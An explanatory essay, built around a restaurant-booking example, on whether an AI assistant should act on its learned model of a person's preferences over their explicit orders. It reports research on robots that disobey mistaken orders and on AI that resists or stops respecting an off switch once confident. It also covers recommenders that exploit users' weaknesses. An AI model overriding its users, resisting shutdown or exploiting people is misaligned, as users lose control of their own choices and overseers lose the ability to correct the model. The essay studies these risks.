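# Whether an AI's learned model of a person's preferences should be trusted over what the person says they want, and whether people would accept its corrections

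## A machine's model of what you want, and what happens when you disagree with it

A computer program can use a person's choices, messages and records to estimate what they want. AI assistants, online shops and streaming services all keep such estimates. Sometimes an estimate contradicts what the person says they want, and someone has to decide which to act on. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists give different answers, partly because they mean different things by "preference".

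In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described an AI that has studied a person closely and tells them "this is what you really prefer". The person, almost inevitably, answers "no!" Armstrong listed this disagreement among the limits of his own plan and did not say what should happen next.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described a plan for an AI to work out one person's preferences well enough to act on them safely. The AI first finds the small comparisons the person makes in their head, such as that a film would be better with a particular friend along. It then combines them into a utility function, a single scale that ranks outcomes from worse to better for that person. Meta-preferences, which are preferences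 about one's own preferences (wanting not to want cigarettes, say), also count and can change the weight of the others.

Armstrong thinks a person's statements and choices can both misrepresent what they want, and that the preference itself lies in their private mental picture of which option is better. This makes the "no!" a problem for his view, because the person may refuse even a correct reading of that picture if a machine imposed it on them. He wondered whether involving the person in the construction would help, and even whether the AI should nudge them towards its answer.

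### Four things "what she wants" can mean

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to book a table somewhere lively for Friday night. Her instruction is a reported preference, meaning something a person says they want, in an answer, a request or an order.

Five of Ruth's last six bookings were at quiet restaurants and one was at a lively one. Taken at face value, those choices suggest that she likes quiet restaurants. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. But she may have had other reasons for choosing quiet places. Perhaps her father, who is hard of hearing, came to most of those dinners, or perhaps the lively places were full.

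An inferred preference is a machine's estimate, produced by a learned model. The model may start from the same six bookings, but it adds assumptions about how wants produce behaviour, such as that people make mistakes or sometimes choose to suit the people they are with. A model that took account of Ruth's father might infer that she likes lively places after all. Because of these assumptions, the inferred preference can differ from the revealed one even when both are based on the same record.

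Ruth also has an idealised preference, which is what she would want under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. Suppose the lively restaurant's only free table is next to a band, and the friend she is meeting has bad news to tell her. If she knew this, she would ask for the quiet place. Nobody, including Ruth, has observed this preference, and a model that predicts her bookings very well may still get it badly wrong. Armstrong deliberately distinguished idealised preferences from the ones people actually have. He told the Future of Life Institute that refining a person's preferences until they are all consistent risks losing valuable ones, and that he wanted a messier synthesis of people's actual preferences.

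### Accuracy, authority and acceptance

Ruth says she wants somewhere lively, but her assistant's model suggests she wants somewhere quiet. This raises three questions. Is Ruth or the model more accurate about what she wants, which of them has the authority to decide what gets booked, and would Ruth accept the correction if the assistant offered it? People often establish an answer to one of these questions and then assume an answer to another without arguing for it.

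Knowing more accurately what a person wants does not by itself give anyone the authority to decide for them. Ruth's husband may know better than she does which restaurant she will enjoy, but if he changes her booking behind her back, she has a complaint even if the evening goes well. An order also does not carry authority just because somebody gave it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

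People may reject a correction that is right, as in Armstrong's scene, or accept one that is wrong. A small change to an example in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's January 2026 announcement about its Gemini assistant, illustrates the second error. Gemini might see hundreds of photographs of a man at a golf course and assume that he loves golf, when in fact he goes because he loves his son. Google expects him to object. But a man who had never thought much about it could just as well agree, wrongly, that he must be fond of golf.

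Accepting that the model is right about your preferences doesn't give it the authority to decide for you either. Ruth can agree that the model has her taste exactly right and still tell it to book the lively place, because how she spends her Friday is up to her.

### How a model learns from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a goal and the program finds behaviour that achieves it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead watches behaviour and infers a goal that would explain it.

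Milli and colleagues model a person who knows what they want and a robot that doesn't, where both do well only if the person gets it. At each step the person gives an order. The robot describes every possible action by its features (for a restaurant these might be noise, price and distance), and to learn what the person wants, it has to discover how much weight they put on each. A blindly obedient robot carries out the latest order. Another kind of robot estimates the weights from the whole history of orders and takes the action that scores best on its estimate, which may not be the one the person has just ordered. The researchers concede that a coffee machine that overrode your order in this way would probably sell badly.

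To get from behaviour back to wants, the robot needs an assumption about how often people choose what they want, since behaviour alone cannot supply one, as Armstrong and a co-author had proved. If people always chose the best option, one lively booking would be enough to refute the idea that Ruth prefers quiet. People are not like that. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

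P(choice a) ∝ exp(U(a)/β)

Here U(a) is the value the person places on option a, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over all the options gives the probabilities. The parameter β measures how much the person errs. They almost always pick the best option when β is close to zero, but choose more or less at random when it is very large, so an observer can then learn almost nothing from their choices. In between, mistakes are common when two options are close in value and rare when one is much better.

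Some papers multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β means a more rational chooser. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) does this, and calls the rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The rule is also used to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a scoring model to the results. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard version uses a single fixed β for all the comparisons, and proposes varying it so that judgements probably distorted by a bias count for less.

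### Ruth's order, worked through

Suppose Ruth likes either quiet restaurants or lively ones, and she picks the kind she likes 80% of the time. She is then 4 times as likely to pick that kind as the other. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so under the rule, the kind she likes must be worth about 1.39β more to her.

The model starts from even odds. Each quiet booking is four times as likely if she likes quiet places as if she likes lively ones, so it multiplies the odds for quiet by 4, and each lively booking divides them by 4. Her five quiet bookings raise the odds to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, and her one lively booking lowers them to 256 to 1.

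Now Ruth orders a lively restaurant for Friday. The model treats the order as one more choice and divides the odds by 4 again. That leaves odds of 64 to 1 for quiet, a probability of about 98.5%, so the model still concludes that she likes quiet restaurants, despite her order. The model is working correctly. If its assumptions hold, 64 of every 65 diners with Ruth's record and order really do like quiet restaurants. She would have to ask for a lively place four times in a row, including Friday, to bring the odds back to even.

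The result depends heavily on β. The table holds the difference in value between the two kinds of restaurant at 1.39 and varies only how error-prone the model assumes Ruth is.

| β | Choices that match her taste | Odds for quiet after six bookings | Odds for quiet after the lively order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 16 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 256 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 65,536 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 |

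Somewhat perversely, the more reliable the model rates Ruth's choices, the more strongly its estimate goes against her present one, because it also gives more weight to her five earlier choices.

An explicit order should probably count for more than an old booking, but it would have to count for much more to outweigh the bookings here. If Ruth states her taste correctly 99 times out of 100, her order divides the 256 to 1 odds in favour of quiet by 99, which still leaves them at about 2.6 to 1. Her order outweighs the bookings only if the model assumes that she misstates her taste less than once in 257 times.

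A more damaging objection is that the model considers only two possibilities. Perhaps Ruth's taste changes from night to night and she wants each kind about half the time. If that is added as a third hypothesis and all three start out equally likely, the same seven pieces of evidence give quiet 62%, changeable 37% and lively 1%. If her taste is changeable, her old bookings carry no information about Friday, and her order is the only evidence of what she wants that night. The two-way model could never learn this, however many dinners it recorded, because it had no way to represent it. Researchers call a model misspecified when it rests on wrong assumptions about what the person cares about or how they choose, and such a model can still report odds of 64 to 1.

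### Where these models are in 2026

Commercial assistants use a language model to infer what a person seems to like from their records, rather than calculating odds over two hypotheses about restaurants. The same conflict with the person can still arise.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT goes through a user's past conversations in the background and synthesises what matters, without waiting to be asked to remember anything. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for someone it knows prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's measure of how well ChatGPT keeps to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, which still leaves considerable room for error.

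*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini can look up a user's past restaurant reservations to recommend new ones. The paper also describes several kinds of error. Gemini may take a receipt for heavy metal tickets as a sign of the user's own taste when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. It also sometimes overlooks corrections. For example, a user says that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. That last failure resembles Ruth's case, but the cause is different. Her model took the order into account but had more evidence against it, whereas Gemini lost track of what the user had said.

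Mistakes matter more once the assistant can spend money. On 17 November 2026 Josh Woodward of Google announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks, which lets Gemini act on a user's behalf, was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Tasks draws on the user's emails, calendar and payment cards, phones businesses to make appointments, and completes purchases up to a spending cap that the user can set. When Woodward had it buy a charger, it first asked him about wattage and colour. Asking is often the simplest way to avoid the problem, but it doesn't help in a case like Ruth's, where the person has already answered and the model's prediction contradicts the answer.

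Recommendation systems have been predicting people's tastes for much longer, and some began with something close to revealed preference. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) says that for years the company's software treated everything a listener streamed as representative of their taste, so a parent who played the *Bluey* theme song on repeat for a child would find it among their own recommendations. The trend since then has been to show people the model. Since June 2026, Instagram has offered users throughout the app an AI-written summary of the topics that shape what they see, and Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* says they can ask for more or less of each.

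Officially, then, these companies defer to what the person says. Users can correct a mistake, and Google suggests just telling Gemini "I don't like golf", but they have to notice the mistake first. Armstrong's AI tells the person its verdict, so they can reject it, whereas an assistant that leaves the lively restaurants off its list without saying so gives them nothing to reject. Since March 2026, people have also been able to import memories from other companies' assistants into Gemini. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, David Gaertner (2026) makes a related complaint about such memories, that they hold "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

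### Four positions on Ruth's booking

People hold roughly four views on this conflict. Some think the assistant should act on the model if it is good enough, because the point of helping Ruth is to get her what she wants, and her order is only evidence of that. Others think her order is final because the dinner is hers, and a better guess about what she wants doesn't give anyone else the right to decide. A third group thinks the assistant should aim for what Ruth would say if she knew the facts and had thought them over, whatever her order and her record suggest. A fourth group denies that Ruth has a hidden preference for the model to be right about, because what she wants is partly unsettled until somebody asks her or she has to choose.

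## The case for acting on the model

People who think the assistant should act on a good enough model treat Ruth's order as evidence of which dinner she will enjoy. It is usually very good evidence, but so are her earlier bookings and anything she has said about noise. People also misspeak, forget things and order in a hurry. An assistant that weighs everything it knows will sometimes conclude that an order is a mistake. If those conclusions are usually right, Ruth will enjoy her dinners more than she would with an assistant that does whatever she last said.

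Software has overridden people on these grounds for decades. Milli and colleagues mention "Do What I Mean" software from 1970, which worked out what a programmer had meant to write and corrected the error. They also mention remote-controlled robots that act on an estimate of the operator's aim instead of copying unsteady movements exactly. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines make mistakes too, so people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

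A programmer who sees a typing error corrected usually agrees at once. Ruth's case is harder because she may look at the quiet restaurant and still say she meant lively. The argument for acting on the model has to cover her case too. Milli and colleagues state that argument mathematically.

### A robot that can disobey

At each step in their model, the person orders an action, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. Both then get the same reward, which is the sum of the action's features, each multiplied by the weight the person puts on it. As in Ruth's case, the robot has to infer those weights from orders that are sometimes mistaken. Three of the four researchers had already used the off-switch game to study a robot deciding whether to let a person switch it off, but there they took the robot's uncertainty as given.

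Most of the paper also assumes that each decision is independent of the next. Friday's dinner doesn't affect Saturday's options, and the robot never has a reason to try something just to see what happens.

They then define two quantities:

obedience = P(robot's action = person's order)

autonomy advantage = E[reward from robot's action − reward from person's order]

P stands for probability and E for the expected value, or long-run average. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. It can get a positive advantage only by sometimes disobeying, but disobeying can also make the advantage negative.

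### Why the best robot does at least as well as an obedient one

The paper's first theorem is that the optimal robot's autonomy advantage is at least zero at every step. This robot starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each order. It then takes the available action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward, even after it has counted the order as evidence.

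On Friday, the odds in Ruth's model were 64 to 1 that she likes quiet restaurants, and with β at 1, the kind she likes is worth 1.39 more to her than the other kind. Compared with obeying her, booking the quiet restaurant gains her 1.39 with probability 64/65 and loses her 1.39 with probability 1/65, an expected gain of about 1.35.

Another theorem shows that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the person is rational, meaning that they always order the best action. A rational person's orders are best under all the weights the robot still considers possible, so it never has a reason to disobey. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns enough to recognise them. Its obedience then falls towards the share of orders that are best, provided its estimate converges on the true weights.

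The proof is hard to fault, but it assumes a lot. The robot's starting probabilities and its account of how people err have to be right, and the reward has to include everything the person cares about. Ruth may mind being overruled, and if she minds by more than 1.35, the assistant should book the lively place. A defender of the model can accept this and add being overruled to the list of features, to be weighed against the benefits. Those who think her order is final will reply that her right to decide is not something for the assistant to weigh.

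### What an error-prone person gains

People who are worse at giving orders eventually gain more from a robot that can disobey, but they wait longer for that gain. A model of Ruth's taste helps her only on nights when she asks for the wrong kind of restaurant, so it helps her more if she does this often. But her mistakes also make her choices weaker evidence of her taste, so the model takes longer to learn it.

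The table shows this calculation for Ruth. The kind of restaurant she likes is worth 1.39 more to her throughout, and the model starts from even odds and uses the correct β.

| β | Orders that match her taste | Average gain per night once the model knows her taste | Average number of bookings before the odds for the right kind reach 256 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.46 | 24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.28 | 6.7 |
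| 0.5 | 94% | 0.08 | 2.3 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. An assistant that starts overriding people early is therefore riskiest for the people who could benefit most from it later.

The gains are also smaller than the argument might suggest. With two options, the noisy-rationality rule limits the average gain to about 0.28β per decision however much is at stake, because people who follow the rule almost never make large mistakes. If β is 1, someone who stood to lose 10 by ordering the wrong option would do so about once in 22,000 decisions. Real people sometimes make terrible choices, and overriding them is most tempting then. But noisy rationality doesn't explain such choices, so the theorems give little guidance about them.

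### A birthday the model doesn't know about

Suppose Friday is the birthday of a friend who loves noisy restaurants. This makes the lively place worth 3 more to Ruth than usual, which easily outweighs her own taste for quiet, so she is right to tell the assistant to book it. But the assistant's model includes noise, price and distance, not birthdays, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake. It books the quiet place, expecting to leave her 1.35 better off, but leaves her 1.61 worse off. An obedient assistant would have booked the lively place without knowing about the birthday.

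Milli and colleagues simulated the general case, with ten options at each decision and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones, a result the researchers call "rebellion regret". More data does not necessarily help, because fifty more ordinary dinners would make Ruth's assistant surer that she likes quiet places but teach it nothing about birthdays.

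Extra features have the opposite effect. If the assistant can see the birthday in Ruth's calendar, and its model includes the possibility that birthdays make a lively restaurant worth 1.39 more to her than a quiet one, it can explain her order without assuming she made a mistake. It will obey her if it gave this possibility at least about a one in five chance before she ordered. Without the feature, the same order left the odds at 64 to 1 against her.

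If birthdays make no difference to Ruth, the extra feature will lead the assistant to follow a few mistaken orders. It will learn in time that birthdays don't matter to her, though, and in the simulations robots with irrelevant features still eventually reached the maximum advantage. The researchers conclude that it is far better to give a robot too many features than too few.

### How a robot can check what it is missing

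The way a robot estimates the weights also affects how readily it obeys. One common method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the person's orders so far most probable, ignoring the robot's prior beliefs about them. If any weights would favour the first action a new user orders, the method picks such weights, so the robot obeys.

The optimal robot may disobey a person's first order. Suppose 90% of an assistant's customers like quiet restaurants. When a new customer asks for a lively one, the odds that they prefer quiet fall only from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so the optimal assistant overrides the request. This depends on β, which measures how error-prone the assistant assumes the customer is. With a β of 0.5 instead of 1, it would have obeyed, so it also has to get β right. A wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, because it scales all the estimated weights by the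 same factor and leaves the best action the same.

Milli and colleagues use this reliable obedience to first orders to test whether the robot is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it also fits weights to that order alone, as if it were the first it had received, and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action. If its features are complete, it nearly always would have, even when the order was a mistake. If it often would not have, the person is ordering things that no weighting of its features could justify. The robot then probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

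Ruth is choosing among three restaurants. One is cheap and quiet, one is expensive and loud, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both price and noise. She picks the third. If she prefers lower prices and less noise, the first restaurant is better, and if she prefers higher prices and more noise, the second is. If she wants less of one and more of the other, one of the first two is still best unless the two preferences cancel out exactly and all three restaurants tie. Her reason must be something the model leaves out, such as a dish her friend likes.

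In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test only works when there are several options to choose from. If Ruth is choosing between one quiet restaurant and one lively one, some weight on noise will explain either preference, so the assistant will pass the test and still get the birthday wrong. The test could also miss the problem if nobody has a birthday during the trial period. The researchers want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but advise that robots err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

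### Mistakes that look like tastes

Noisy rationality assumes that people's mistakes are random and tend to cancel out over many choices, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose Ruth's booking app lists quiet restaurants first, and she usually takes the top result because she is busy. Her record then leans towards quiet places for a reason unrelated to her taste, and a longer record only makes the model more confident that she prefers them. The model ends up using a habit to overrule the one choice she thought about.

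Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on behaviour may mistake a person's irrationalities for preferences and then optimise for them. They add that some of the assumptions a model needs to tell preferences from mistakes seem so obvious that nobody may think to write them down. They also worry that a system that does learn a person's irrationalities can exploit them.

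They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features relevant to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that work on their weaknesses. The user is more likely to finish a video that matches them on both, but gets value only from the match with their preferences. Zero is the value of whatever else they would have done with the time.

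When the recommender had full information about its users and aimed to get them to finish videos, they finished about 77% but were left worse off, with an average value of about −2.4. A second version used the same information to choose the video each user would most enjoy. Users finished only about 46% of these, but the average value was about +3. A third version also aimed for finished videos but started with information only about users' preferences. It served users better than the other watch-time versions at first, then worse as it learned their weaknesses.

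This objection to Milli and colleagues is weaker than it may seem, because their robot shares the person's goal, while the harmful recommenders were designed to get views. The recommender that served its users best acted on a model of what they wanted, even though they were more likely to watch something else. This is what the case for acting on the model recommends, and it was possible because Gorman and Armstrong had specified which features were preferences and which were weaknesses. A real assistant has to work that out, and a company that earns money from bookings or views may have little reason to make sure it does so correctly.

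### Wrong models since 2017

Later work on reward learning mostly weakens the case for overriding people and strengthens the advice to err towards obedience. The theorem about the optimal robot still holds, but researchers have found more ways for a model to be wrong, and some do far more damage than a wrong β.

Even the finding about β depends on mistakes being random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tested systematic mistakes. The researchers trained language models on simulated judgements, three quarters of which favoured an answer reflecting a known bias, such as letting an initial figure sway a later estimate. On the larger of two test sets, the original model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β, this fell to about 1.7% for every value they tried. When a second language model flagged judgements that looked biased and training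 gave them less weight, the figure rose to 67.6%.

A better model of human error can improve accuracy considerably, at least where something can recognise the error. Compared with training with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for biases that the second model detected reliably, but by at most one point for those it could barely detect. These questions had an unbiased answer to compare with, whereas nobody has one for Ruth's taste in restaurants. The researchers see a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback. They defend the approach by saying that they reinterpret judgements only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational.

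Other problems appear when choices affect what happens later, a case the 2017 analysis mostly leaves out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant whose model treats means as ends will cook her more vegetables.

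They prove that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. In their example, an agent waits in a state worth 0 until it can move on. It must then pass through an unpleasant step, worth −1, to reach a goal, and afterward it goes back to waiting. Say the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance each turn of being able to move on. If it goes for the goal at every opportunity, the person gets an average of about 0.97 per turn. Now suppose the learned model values the unpleasant step at 5, because people choose it on their way to the goal. The agent then scores best by its own model if it stays at that step forever, and the person gets −1 every turn. An agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge did something similar when it climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there.

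In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed more generally that the three most common models of choice, including noisy rationality, can be highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. They recommend caution in using these models to infer what people want.

Milli and colleagues also assume that the person already knows what they want. Someone who has just moved to a new city may still be finding out which restaurants they like, and their early bookings then reflect guesses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that noisy rationality is not itself a model of learning, so it adds the assumption that the person's estimate of what is good for them gets closer to the truth over time. This assumption would be a reason for a model to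 give Ruth's latest order more weight than her oldest bookings.

What people ask for can also depend on what they think the machine can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, the result suggests another way to misread Ruth. She may ask for a lively restaurant she knows because she doubts that the assistant can find a good quiet one.

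In some of the newer work, the AI asks about the feature in doubt instead of obeying or overriding the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry coffee across a table by watching a person do it. If the person's distance from a laptop varies a lot, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. It looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations.

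In a test of this with 12 people and a real robot arm, what the robot learned improved slightly when it named the feature. It got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation or first showed people what it would do. The improvement depended on telling the learning algorithm which feature people had been paying attention to. When the algorithm was given that information in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature did change what people demonstrated.

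Extra features also have drawbacks. Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant, because asking about them wastes people's attention and each one multiplies the combinations the robot has to consider. This is in tension with the 2017 advice to include too many, since a filter that drops birthdays brings back the original problem of a missing feature. Their robot can ask about the laptop only because the laptop is on its list. Likewise, an assistant with no feature for birthdays can't ask Ruth about one, though it could ask her why she wants somewhere lively.

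## The case for the person's word being final

Some people think the assistant should do what Ruth says because it is unsure what she wants and will usually get her a better dinner by letting her decide. Others think the dinner is hers, so she would have the right to decide even if the assistant knew her taste perfectly. Both groups would book the lively restaurant today. They will disagree more as the model improves, because only the argument from uncertainty gets weaker.

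### What a robot gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument from uncertainty as a simple game. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth some other amount that only the person knows. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person.

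If the person never makes mistakes, the robot does no worse by waiting, because the person will allow the action when it is good for them and stop it when it is bad. The researchers prove that waiting is strictly better than the alternatives whenever the robot sees some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. But the person's choice must carry information about what they want, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving the off switch connected if lightning triggered it at random.

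Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering a non-refundable weekend away for her. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would enjoy the trip, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would cost her 20. Booking without asking is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability ε:

value of asking = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 6 − 14ε

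Asking is therefore better than doing nothing as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. Even if Ruth were wrong two times in five, the assistant should still leave the decision to her.

Then the assistant reads Ruth's old travel emails and becomes 95% sure that she would enjoy the trip. Booking without asking is now worth 8.5, and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, so asking is better only if she errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Her reliability has not changed. The table continues the calculation.

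| Chance that she would enjoy the trip | Value of booking without asking | Value of asking if she never errs | Asking is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The rule is simpler for the restaurant, where Ruth gains as much from a right booking as she loses from a wrong one. There the assistant should let her decide only if she is less likely to be wrong than its model is. After her order, the model gave a 1 in 65 chance that she likes lively places. In the model, she orders the wrong kind 1 time in 5, so the assistant's uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to her.

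Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action as it gets better. A correction is a choice that overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks towards zero, leaving only the loss from letting an error-prone person overrule a good guess.

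A designer could keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it continues to consult people. When the researchers tried this, the robot became less useful past a certain point to the people it was meant to help, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns a person's tastes from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter they prefer in a risotto, and the person sometimes cannot tell similar options apart. The paper confirms that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

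### When the model has finished learning

Critics call this weakness the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know the colour. People try to persuade the AI to let them switch it off because of its ignorance, but once it asks them for the colour and they tell it, it no longer has that reason to let them.

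An AI that can foresee this has a motive to resist earlier. It can refuse to be switched off, finish learning what people want, and then act on its conclusion. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information, but they warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide. Ruth's assistant already has other sources in her email and calendar.

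Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the game's inventors, answered the critics in an exchange that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces. He argued that an AI could become certain that people want something as bad as paperclips only if its designers' starting assumptions had ruled out what people really want. He added that an AI whose model of human preferences was off by 0.1% would probably still do much better for people than they could do on their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that an AI stops asking when it expects no further evidence worth having, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on something far from what people value.

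They disagree about whether an AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The example of Ruth's assistant, which has no feature for birthdays, suggests that it can, at least on a small scale, and additional ordinary dinners only make the assistant less likely to consult her. Under the argument from uncertainty, the robot has the least reason to respect an off switch when its model is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

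### Two more ways for deference to fail

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might not defer even while it still has a lot to learn, partly because it might not value learning. The case for asking rests on a theorem proved by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, which implies that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update their beliefs correctly. Designers may prefer an AI that pays special attention to the worst case, and such an AI can rationally avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. An AI may also have good reason to doubt that it will always update correctly, since in many problems exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can do.

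The other reason is that an AI might not trust the answer. Neth imagines Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead Rob because a poor phone line turns her "yes" into a "no", or because she is lying, perhaps to herself.

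An AI can pay close attention to what people say and still never defer to them. Rob can value her answer as evidence without letting it decide. At an error rate of 2%, letting her answer decide is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing it and then choosing for himself is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book no matter what she says. Ruth's assistant treated her order the same way.

Neth grants that Rob can reasonably ignore Alice if his starting beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, and that may be no easier.

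Engineers could also try to build in deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an AI would not need to be uncertain about its goal to accept being switched off. The proposal addresses how to get an AI to accept a person's decision, but doesn't explain why the decision should be theirs. Most work on the off-switch problem assumes that all that matters is how far people get what they prefer, an assumption that Benavoli and colleagues say they may find problematic.

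### An argument that does not depend on accuracy

The argument from Ruth's right to decide has four premises:

1. Some choices are Ruth's own, because they affect mainly her, or affect other people only with their agreement.
2. Her voluntary decision about such a choice settles what others may do about it, even if a different decision would be better for her.
3. When she orders a lively restaurant, she is making a decision and not predicting what she will enjoy.
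4. Better evidence about what she will enjoy does not show that she decided something else.

If these are true, the assistant should book the lively place however accurate its model becomes.

John Stuart Mill defended the first two in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill thought other people may reason or even plead with someone who is about to choose badly, but may not compel them for their own good. So the assistant can remind Ruth that she usually books quiet places, but it can't book one against her order.

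One of Mill's reasons does depend on accuracy. He believed that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, which was a safer assumption in 1859 than it is now that an assistant can read years of someone's messages. But he also thought that a sensible person's way of living is best for them "because it is his own mode", and having more data about Ruth doesn't weaken that reason.

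The American philosopher Joel Feinberg relied on this second kind of reason in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he compared a person's autonomy to the sovereignty of a country. A better-run neighbour has no right to take over a country just because that country runs its economy badly. Feinberg also refused to weigh a person's right to govern themselves against their own good. On his view, the assistant would wrong Ruth by changing her booking even if she never found out.

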